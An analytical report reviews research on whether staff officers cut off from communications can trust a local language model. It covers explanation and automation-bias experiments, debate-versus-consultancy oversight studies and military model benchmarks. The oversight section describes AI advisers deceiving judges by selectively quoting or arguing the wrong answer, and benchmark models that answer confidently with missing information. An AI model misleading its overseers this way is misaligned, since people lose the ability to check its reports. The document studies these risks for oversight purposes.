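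The researchers also removed the links from some answers that had explanations. This raised acceptance of wrong answers from 77% to 83% and lowered acceptance of right ones from 80% to 78%. The change is modest, perhaps because so few people used the links when they had them. Military staff might also react differently to missing sources. Some participants took the lack of links as a warning about the answer, but officers who know that the radio is down would have no reason to blame the model.

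*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people evidence with giving them an explanation instead. Researchers at Australia's national science agency asked members of the public to check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. Each person was given the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's justification of the answer. People given the paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the article, and faster. People given the justifications were also quick, but they caught fewer errors and trusted the AI too much. Some preliminary evidence suggested that this problem was worse for complex answers, such as a study's recommendations.

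Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although its responses to wrong ones sometimes included objections. An officer who asks the local model why the regiment will arrive by dawn is asking it to justify an answer, much as they did. Asking whether the regiment will arrive by dawn, and what would make it late, at least avoids telling the model which side to argue.

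### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. They recruited 208 crowdworkers from six English-speaking countries and gave each eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For every claim, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The verdicts came from a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run locally. The researchers selected the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

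Two boxes below the verdict each opened to show a short extract from an online article. The model had based its verdict on these two extracts. One group of participants got no explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. A second group read the model's reasons for its verdict, and a third read its reasons for being more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to particular parts of the extracts. Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

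The researchers made this choice after trying the experiment on a few people who described their thoughts aloud. In the first version, participants judged whether the claim was true, with no time limit. They often just read the evidence and ignored the AI. To get participants to pay attention to the AI, the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. When people have short, relevant evidence, they may not need the model's opinion.

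| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Right predictions used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong predictions used | 36% | 39% | 32% |

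People with an explanation were much less likely to open every document, but they still opened many. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any. People in all three groups said they used the evidence in about two-thirds of their decisions. Some may have found the explanation and one document enough. Others used the documents to check the explanation, and one wrote that they could "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanation.

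On average, participants used 36% of the wrong predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the experiment's researchers, includes a later version of the paper with a separate test of these errors. If explanations had no effect, differences between the groups at least as large as those observed would arise by chance about 31% of the time. The explanations therefore went halfway toward replacing the evidence, and the test did not detect an increase in errors.

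These participants could safely read less because they could still see whatever they had skipped with one click. If an explanation seemed odd, they could open the box and check. The battalion's officers will have the same doubts about odd explanations, but they have no such material to check for the regiment's position.

After the eight claims, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the AI. Those with higher trust more often said they had used the explanations (a correlation of 0.26), and those with lower trust more often said they had used the evidence (−0.29). Both links are fairly weak, and trust accounts for 7% to 8% of the differences in what people said they used. Because trust was measured last, it is unclear whether people used the evidence because they distrusted the AI or came to distrust it because the evidence showed them its errors. Participants' comments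 support both possibilities.

Warren and colleagues also report that people with higher trust accepted more of the AI's predictions, with a correlation of 0.43, but they report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups barely differed in trust or acceptance, so it is hard to see how both results could be right. The correlations with the use of explanations and evidence do not have this problem, though they depend on what people said they had used.

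If distrust does lead people to check the evidence, losing the communications link affects sceptical officers most. Trusting officers read the explanation with or without the link. Sceptical officers would have checked the intelligence feed, and without it they must rely on the explanation or their own knowledge, or reject the estimate. We can't tell from the experiment which they would do, because everyone in it had access to the evidence.

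In Sun, people accepted the AI's prediction in 50% of the decisions where they said they used the evidence and 64% of those where they said they did not. When they did not use the evidence, they used the explanation 59% of the time and their own knowledge 27% of the time. But they chose not to use it, presumably often because the answer already looked convincing. The figures also combine right and wrong predictions, so the lower acceptance with evidence might reflect better judgment or just more caution.

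After five minutes, the evidence and the explanation both disappeared, and the participant had to decide at once. This time limit did not test what people do when only the explanation remains. Most participants probably never reached it, since an average session took 30 minutes, including the instructions and the questionnaire.

The researchers also removed the names of the sources from the extracts, which a staff would want, so that participants would not judge by reputation. They told participants to treat all the extracts as reasonably reliable. Even so, some people found the evidence hard to trust, and several looked for clues in the writing style or the use of statistics. One was inclined to side with the AI if the evidence contained "actual numbers". Staff could rely on the same clues if a passage in the carried library had no date or origin.

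### Why explanations misled people in one experiment and not clearly in another

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but Warren and colleagues found no significant effect. Access to evidence may account for the difference. Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page and search a website for the relevant sentence, and most did not. Warren and colleagues' participants only had to open a box and read a few lines. The explanations in that study also quoted the extracts, so participants who saw both could notice when a quotation was out of context. This fits the rule that people check when checking is likely to catch an error and takes little effort. If this account is right, explanations did no significant harm in Warren and colleagues' study because participants also had the evidence, and a unit that lost its evidence could not count on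 the same result.

But this is an inference from two experiments that also differed in their questions, models and kinds of explanation, among other things. Warren and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering trivia. The choices people were given affected the results too. Someone who doubted the assistant in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to commit to the opposite answer, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research. That option probably explains much of the gap between the 36% of wrong predictions accepted in one experiment and the roughly 70% to 80% in the other. The battalion may not have that option either at 23:00 with no link.

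The results are also closer than they first appear. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation without links raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, explaining the verdict raised it by 4.0 points over no explanation, while explaining the certainty lowered it by 3.4. Warren and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, not a small one. In each of the two groups, 69 people judged four wrong predictions, so the margin of error on the 4-point rise is roughly 8 points either way. Their data therefore fit both no effect and an effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

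Si and colleagues' experiment is a better test of the access account because it compared people with and without an explanation, both when they had evidence passages and when they didn't. On claims that the model got wrong, an explanation lowered accuracy by 14 points without the passages, from 49% to 35%, and by 11 points with them, from 54% to 43%. The 3-point difference means little with only 16 people per group and about 70 judgments of wrong answers in each, but it gives no support to the idea that seeing the evidence is enough to protect people from being misled by an explanation.

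One reason may be the amount of reading. Ten Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 188 words come to almost 1,900 words per claim, far more than the two short extracts that Warren and colleagues provided. The explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment also included the model's verdict, which people with only the passages never saw, so part of the damage may have come from the verdict itself. In the other two experiments everyone saw the AI's answer, which better isolates the effect of adding reasons.

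People given only an explanation performed poorly in all three experiments that included such a group. This finding is better supported than any particular account of how evidence would have helped them. Evidence seems to protect readers more when they can easily find a short, relevant passage. This favours storing the regiment's march rates on one marked page in the library the battalion carries, and not only somewhere in a 600-page manual.

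### From crowdworkers to staff officers

All these participants were members of the public, and most had little reason to know the answers. Officers have training, experience and much more at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some evidence on how much these differences matter. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, who did a target identification exercise in May 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same exercise for an earlier study. Each person made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

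The cadets were less prone than the civilians to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues had considered the opposite result equally plausible, since officers who must decide quickly might leave more of the decision to a machine. They suggest that West Point's courses on AI and military decisions helped, but say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups may also have contributed. The Army selects its cadets, 236 of the 529 cadets invited to the study volunteered, and the civilians took part earlier, when fewer people were used to AI.

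The exercise also resembles only part of the battalion's problem. Participants had formed their own view before any advice arrived, so they could compare the two. An officer who has lost every feed may have no idea where the regiment is until he sees the model's estimate. The participants were also cadets, students training to become second lieutenants, whereas the battalion's estimates would be checked by experienced staff officers on their second night without sleep.

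Training probably matters more for some claims than for others. An experienced officer partly knows march rates by heart, so crowdworkers' results are likely to understate how well officers would judge claims about them. But training doesn't tell an officer where the regiment is tonight. An officer reading an estimate of its position is in much the same situation as a crowdworker reading about an unfamiliar animal, since both have a fluent paragraph and no independent knowledge. The results should therefore apply best to current facts such as the regiment's position.

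Personal knowledge can also mislead people. When participants in Si and colleagues' study saw only an explanation and wrongly rejected a correct one, 46% of the reasons they gave were personal knowledge or a guess. One person remembered a tour of Alcatraz and judged a false claim about the prison to be true. An officer who once studied a slower regiment could reject a correct arrival time for a similar reason.

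Higher stakes should make officers more careful, as the larger bonus did in the maze experiments. But Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to decisions with serious consequences, since people weigh large losses differently from small gains. Even a motivated officer with nothing to check the regiment's position against can only reread the explanation, which may raise confidence without catching any errors.

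The AIs in these experiments were wrong on between 20% and 50% of the items, and none of the experiments reproduced the error rate of a useful military model. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which reports an experiment on AI support for urgent medical decisions, describes the difficulty of including enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance without including so many that participants stop trusting the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lyell and Coiera, according to which people miss more errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A staff that has used a reliable model for weeks while communications were working may therefore be less alert than the crowdworkers were, even if its officers know far more.

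The participants also worked alone, whereas a military staff has several officers who can disagree, and one of them may know a fact that exposes the model's error. But if the intelligence officer reads the model's explanation and briefs it to the others, they hear it from a trusted colleague and might not know that a model wrote it. If the operations and logistics officers then agree with the estimate, the commander may count three independent opinions when all three came from the model.

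## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source

In some experiments on how to supervise advanced AI, a judge has to answer a question about a text that only an adviser can read. The judge learns about the text only from the adviser, whereas most people in the fact-checking experiments knew at least a little about the claims and many could look at some evidence. The researchers hide the text to imitate a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors can't check. An officer who has lost communications and has a local model as the main remaining source is in much the same position as the judge.

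### One adviser or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used 19 people from New York University, most of them student debaters, as advisers and judges. They used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters long. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, and the judges could almost never guess which was right.

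In consultancy, the judge deals with one adviser. The adviser is randomly assigned to defend the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge isn't told which. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each answer. The adviser then makes a case, quoting from the story, and the judge responds with doubts or questions and new probabilities. They continue until the judge decides to stop, and the last probabilities count as the verdict.

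Debate uses two advisers, one for each answer. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then take turns with the judge, so each debater can attack the other's claims and quote what the other left out. A consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the total length was the same.

The judge also needs a way to tell real quotations from invented ones. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe a simple tool that does this. The adviser puts each quotation between special markers, and a program searches the story for exactly those words, then labels the quotation verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The tool is about as simple as a word processor's search function, so it would run on a laptop with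 no network. It confirms that the words appear in the story, but not that they support the answer or that the next paragraph doesn't contradict them.

### Results up to 2024

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. A consultant who quotes the source accurately can still mislead a judge by choosing which sentences to quote.

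The judges' probabilities were worse than their accuracy suggests. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1, while one who gave the right answer only 5% would score about −4.3. After human consultancies the average was −1.24. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, these judges would have scored no better than if they had always said 50%, because their confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of picking the right answer three times out of four.

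When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Khan and colleagues used models that argued better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and, when prompted again, selected the most persuasive. The researchers trained and selected the human judges, who were right 60% of the time without an adviser, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. When language models were the judges, their accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with more persuasive consultants. A better model isn't necessarily a worse adviser, though, because the researchers kept the share of wrong advice at half, and a better model would usually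 be wrong less often.

The earlier debate results depended heavily on the judge being unable to read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of task, with language models as advisers and mostly weaker models as judges. On the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help. On most of the others, such as mathematics and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave little or no gain. Kenton and colleagues also mention two experiments from 2022 in which short debates between people failed to help judges answer the same kind of questions about hidden articles.

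On the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they were allowed to read it. Debate apparently helped on these tasks largely by showing judges the relevant passages, though it did this less well than the article itself.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Two later experiments with human judges did not use hidden stories. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, on which they often had firm opinions. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged.

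Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The experiment had no source text or quotation tool. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The debate group happened to start below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its gain may be a return to chance. With roughly 90 people in the group, 58% isn't clearly better than guessing.

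| Experiment | Judges | Verified quotations | Before or without advice | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | Yes | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser | People | Yes | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Yes | 48% | 54% | 76% |
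| Rahman and colleagues | People | No | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | No | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

The later experiments support the finding that two opposing advisers help people more than one who is wrong half the time. But the judges were much less accurate than those who had verified quotations, and their confidence was a weaker guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, the rest were 94% accurate. With the same cut-off, the remaining verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment were 74% accurate. The judges' prior opinions and training also differed, as did the subject matter, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap.

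Rahman and colleagues' judges gave less accurate probabilities after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone adviser, than after debates. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates. Lower scores are better, and the consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

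Judges who know little about a question seem to have little protection against a convincing falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive to people with low confidence whether they argued for true or false claims. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Officers are more likely to have that confidence about a march rate than about the regiment's position.

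Using another small model as the judge instead of the officer looks worse. Carro and colleagues tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all three became less accurate after reading a debate. The drop was statistically clear only for Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. These models are not recent, and newer ones of the same size may judge better.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps some model judges and not others. The judges could see both the programming or logic problem and the proposed answer. One model defended its answer, and another, the critic, decided whether to agree. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones,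 and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. These differences plausibly explain when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A full debate may also be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit from one critique with no rebuttals. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also used stories hidden from the judge, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the adviser. Showing the judge two one-sided cases, written independently, closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. A staff with one laptop could do the same by opening a new session, leaving out the first answer, and asking for the best case that the regiment will not arrive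 by dawn.

### An adviser that chooses its own answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use a single model are in a kind of consultancy. An officer deciding whether to accept the local model's estimate is in the same position. The main difference is that the local model defends the answer it produced, rather than one chosen by coin toss, and that answer should be right more than half the time if the model is useful.

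This changes the comparison with debate considerably. In Rahman and colleagues' results, regrouped by whether the consultant was right, a right consultant raised accuracy from 62% to 84% and a wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would be right about 75% of the time. That is better than the 70% they reached after debates, but worse than the 80% they would get by always accepting the consultant's answer. On these figures, debate gives higher accuracy only if the consultant is wrong more than about 30% of the time. The earlier experiment with Wikipedia claims gave a similar threshold, about 40%, for showing people arguments on both sides.

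Kenton and colleagues tested this situation more directly by looking at the cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. On the tasks with a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a comparable debate. But the judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In the debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

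The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a routine fuel estimate, a staff with a good model may lose more by arguing over right answers than it gains by catching wrong ones. Before moving the whole battalion, it might accept several false alarms to catch one serious error. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so at 23:00 the battalion would have time to hold them for the few claims that matter most.

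### What verified quotations can do for a staff

With the library they carry, the staff can have their own version of the quotation tool. If the local model cites a march rate of 15 km/h from a manual, a program can check that the manual contains the quoted sentence. Unlike the judges, the officers can also open the manual. Since Kenton and colleagues' judges did best with the whole article, the officer should read the page when there is time and use the model mainly to find it.

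Khan and colleagues also measured how much the quotations contributed. Model judges were most accurate when advisers could give only quotations, less accurate when advisers added arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. In a debate or consultancy about a hidden story, the arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong. It would be worth testing whether officers also do better when the model gives them passages without its reasoning. For calculations, the reasoning would still be worth keeping.

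A genuine quotation can support a poor inference. In an example from Arnesen and colleagues, two copies of a model argued about why a family in a story was travelling. One quoted a plan to build up a community as evidence that they were missionaries, while the other quoted the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars as evidence that they wanted money. Confirming that both quotations appear in the story would not show which answer was right.

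The battalion could also be misled by a quote that is accurate but out of date. The sentence "the bridge is intact" could match last week's engineer report word for word, and the tool would mark it as verified. If a later report in the library described damage to the bridge, the model might not quote it, just as dishonest consultants held back key passages. An officer can guard against this by searching the library for every mention of the bridge, in date order.

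### When the answer is not in the text

Khan and colleagues used only questions that the story answered, and that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Each question also had two options, one of them right, which makes judging easier because a bad case for one option is evidence for the other. Estimating the regiment's position isn't a choice between two options, so a bad case for 60 km doesn't favour any other distance.

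A quotation can confirm where someone last saw the regiment, but not where it is tonight. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not find out. The staff can therefore infer very little from the accuracies of 84% and 88% about claims concerning a unit's current position. Carro and colleagues' 58% is a closer guide, though even in their experiment the model probably knew more about the subject than the judges did.

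The adviser in these experiments has information that the judge lacks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that consulting advisers can be guaranteed to help only if at least one of them is more capable at the task than the judge. The local model may well be more capable than the officers at finding a rule in a 600-page manual, but not at estimating the regiment's position, because it has no more information about that than they do.

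Two copies of the local model may share the same error, so a debate between them would not change this, and their agreement would also be weak support. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate among model judges removed most of the useful disagreement, and it warns against treating the judges' unanimity afterwards as evidence.

If the staff did have one copy of the model argue that the regiment will reach the crossing by dawn and another argue that it won't, the second could cite the time needed to form the march column and the slower off-road speed. The officers could look up both figures. But the two copies would still calculate the march from the same sighting, which is old.

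## How accurate are the models that fit on field hardware?

In the worked example, the cut-off staff would benefit from accepting the model's estimates unchecked only if fewer than one in twenty were wrong. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for estimates like the one about the regiment. The nearest evidence is from tests of models drawing up battle plans or answering questions about military doctrine. Small models planned very badly but answered doctrine questions fairly well.

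### Drawing up a plan

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models act as commander in 136 battle scenarios. They took the scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. A typical scenario describes the ground, the weather, both forces and their supplies, and any civilians nearby, and the model must then write a detailed plan.

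Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, run only in their developers' data centres. Another three are open models, which anyone can download, but they have hundreds of billions of parameters and also ran in data centres. The last three, Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, have 3 to 4 billion parameters each, and the researchers ran them on a gaming laptop.

Li and colleagues gave each plan up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for assigning suitable forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting the unit's own troops, then divided the total by ten. The three closed models averaged 0.77 to 0.84, the large open models 0.65 to 0.71, and the laptop models 0.17 to 0.22. The laptop models scored 0.33 to 0.39 in open country but 0.11 to 0.16 in towns. Where the laws of war limited the choice, the laptop models complied with them in 31% to 39% of decisions,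 compared with 85% to 92% for the closed models.

A plan can lose points for one serious mistake or for several small ones, so these scores are not error rates. A commander cannot work out from a score of 0.84 how many plans to reject. But a plan that scores two points out of ten gives a commander very little to act on.

GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each scored every plan against a checklist, including their own, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Scoring their own plans may have affected the order at the top, where Claude came first and GPT-5.4 Pro second, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 0.4 between the weakest large model and the strongest small one.

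The tactical marks have a weaker basis than the legal ones. In a sample of 27 scenarios, the three AI judges agreed with human experts in military law about breaches of the laws of war 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison did not cover whether a plan would have worked.

Even a large model can write a bad plan that reads well. In one scenario from Li and colleagues, government troops have to reopen a road past a rebel-held building next to a maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan included a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although the rebels could see that a dust storm ruled one out. The plan also turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams. To protect the hospital, it barred the tanks from firing at the building, but it had the snipers shoot at fuel cans on vehicles in the hospital's courtyard. A staff without communications could catch all three mistakes, because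 each one conflicts with details in the scenario.

### What quantization did to the small models

Li and colleagues ran the laptop models at three levels of precision. Reducing precision from sixteen bits to four saved about ten seconds per answer but lowered each model's score by between a fifth and almost half.

| Model | Plan score, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Legal compliance, 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
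| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 31% | 7.5% |

A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at sixteen bits, so it fits on a good laptop without rounding. The same 8 gigabytes would hold a 16-billion-parameter model rounded to four bits. The useful comparison for a unit is between those two, and *WARBENCH* includes no model of the larger size. Its results are a good reason to test a quantized model at the precision the unit will use, but they don't show that a small unrounded model is better than a larger rounded one.

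### Working from incomplete or conflicting reports

In the basic test, every model had the full scenario. Li and colleagues also ran two tests that come closer to the situation of a battalion that has lost communications and has incomplete information. In one, they deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in each scenario. In the other, they replaced the same percentages of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible.

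Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered its score more than missing sentences did. When conflicting reports replaced 40% of the facts, it scored 0.48, lower than with 60% of the sentences missing. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at the same level of contradiction.

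Li and colleagues read the answers and found that models short of information usually simplified the problem rather than becoming more cautious or asking for what was missing. When a scenario lacked the terrain and the civilians but still gave troop numbers, models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one and ignore the others. The resulting plans sounded no less confident, so a staff could not have told from their tone how much information was missing.

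Some of this drop is due to the missing text rather than the models, since nobody can pick the right target without the sentence describing it. No human staff took the test, so we can't tell how much better good officers would have done. The models also had little reason to ask questions, because the instructions required a detailed plan and the checklist gave no points for asking. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models simplified.

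The results still suggest that when two reports disagree about the bridge, an officer should resolve the conflict before giving them to the model, or at least point it out and ask for a plan that works in either case. Letting the model reconcile the reports seems riskier than omitting them.

Neither test covers old information, which is the battalion's biggest problem. The sighting of the regiment is 36 hours old, but it is neither missing nor in conflict with the staff's other information. A model could do well on both of Li and colleagues' tests and still calculate the march from a position the regiment left a day ago.

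### Answering questions about doctrine

Small models look much better when the task is only to recall what a manual says. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops language-model software for local military hardware. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, they took gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs that other language models had written from military documents. One model summarised each document, another used the summary and a passage to write questions with answers, and another kept, corrected or discarded each pair.

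They then compared the resulting model with GPT-5, one of the best cloud models at the time, on four sets of questions. Another language model marked each answer against a reference answer. The table gives the results with both models set to medium reasoning. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally accurate.

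| Question set | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | 0.10 |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | 0.08 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | 0.42 |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | 0.003 |

FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on four question sets at three reasoning settings, and called any difference with a p-value of 0.05 or more a tie. EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, two losses and seven ties. One loss was on the medic questions at the high setting, where it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5. The company counts the ties as matches when it says its model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 nearly everywhere.

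A tie on a small test doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. If one model misses 10 of 142 questions and another misses 14, the second makes 40% more errors, but luck alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time. At the same error rates over 5,000 questions, the models would miss about 352 and 493, and luck could not plausibly explain the difference. The real cyber result closely resembles the 142-question example. It is consistent with the other model making anywhere from less than half to more than twice as many errors as GPT-5. To show that two models are equally good, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then ask enough questions to rule out a larger one.

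The developer also wrote and holds the tests. Three of the four question sets came from an adapted version of the process that produced EdgeRunner 20B's training data, although FitzGerald and colleagues changed the instructions, removed close duplicates and had three Army officers check the questions. EdgeRunner 20B had therefore been trained on similar answers, while GPT-5 had only general training. One sample question, about the steps in a particular Army manual on field sanitation, mostly tests whether the model was trained on that manual. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber questions from scratch. EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 on these at the low and medium settings and fewer at the high setting, but all these differences could be due to chance.

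The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons and lets U.S. military members and civil servants request an audit. Secrecy helps keep the questions out of other models' training data, but it stops most outsiders from repeating the test. The company also publishes only relative error rates, while a staff needs the absolute rate to decide whether to check an answer. "39% more" errors could mean an increase from 2 per 100 answers to about 3, or from 20 to about 28.

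Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) do give absolute scores, from a much smaller test at the Brazilian Air Force. Four image analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions on radio waves and antennas, using the air force's manual on identifying electronic equipment. Three got all ten right and the other got eight. They took 15 to 42 minutes, averaging 26.5. Three local models answered the same questions on a laptop with no network, using passages that software retrieved from the manual.

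| Model | Answer only | Time | With written justification | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 of 10 | 7.1 min | 8 of 10 | 20.3 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 8 of 10 | 23.7 min | 8 of 10 | 38.0 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 0.5 min | 5 of 10 | 7.4 min |

Qwen's score of 8 out of 10 matches only the lowest of the four human scores, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. An 8 out of 10 is also consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 49% and 94%. The analysts worked without AI, so the test does not show whether a model would have made them faster or more accurate.

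### What it costs to ask for reasons

Every model in the Brazilian test became slower when it had to justify each answer in two to four lines. Qwen took almost three times as long, and its total of 20 minutes was only six minutes less than the analysts' average. It was much faster than the analysts only when it printed a single letter, which gives an officer no reasoning to check. The two 14-billion-parameter models were slow partly because they did not fit in the laptop's 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the computer had to keep moving data back and forth. A laptop with more graphics memory would run them faster.

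Llama's score fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a small model can make an early mistake in its justification and then choose an answer to fit. This could well happen, because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. But the researchers also used a temperature of 0.3 with justifications and 0 without. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, so Llama may have done worse because its answers were more random.

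Ten questions are also too few to show that anything changed. If a model that gets 60% of such questions right took two separate ten-question tests, its scores would differ by two or more about half the time. Repeating the same ten questions would give steadier scores, but two changed answers would still be weak evidence of a change. A staff could easily separate the causes by running the test with and without justifications at both temperatures, many times and with more questions. Llama answers ten questions without justifications in half a minute, so much of this could be done in an afternoon.

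*WARBENCH* gives some evidence in the other direction. Five of its models have an optional mode for working through a problem before answering, which raised their plan scores by 0.01 to 0.03 and their legal compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B, the only small model of the five, improved slightly on both. Li and colleagues think the mode helped mainly because the models mentioned legal limits before deciding. The two results do not contradict each other, because working through a problem is a different task from writing a short justification for a reader. Together, they give no good accuracy-based reason to stop asking for explanations.

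### Why the small models did well in one place and badly in another

The three tests differ in the task, the size of the local models and the information supplied.

| | Li and colleagues | FitzGerald and colleagues | Dantas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a battle plan | Answer doctrine questions in writing | Choose answers about a manual |
| Local models | 3 to 4 billion parameters | 20 billion | 8 to 14 billion |
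| Information supplied | Full scenario | The question only | Passages from the manual |
| Local result | 0.17 to 0.22 out of 1 | Mixed results against GPT-5 | 5 to 8 out of 10 |
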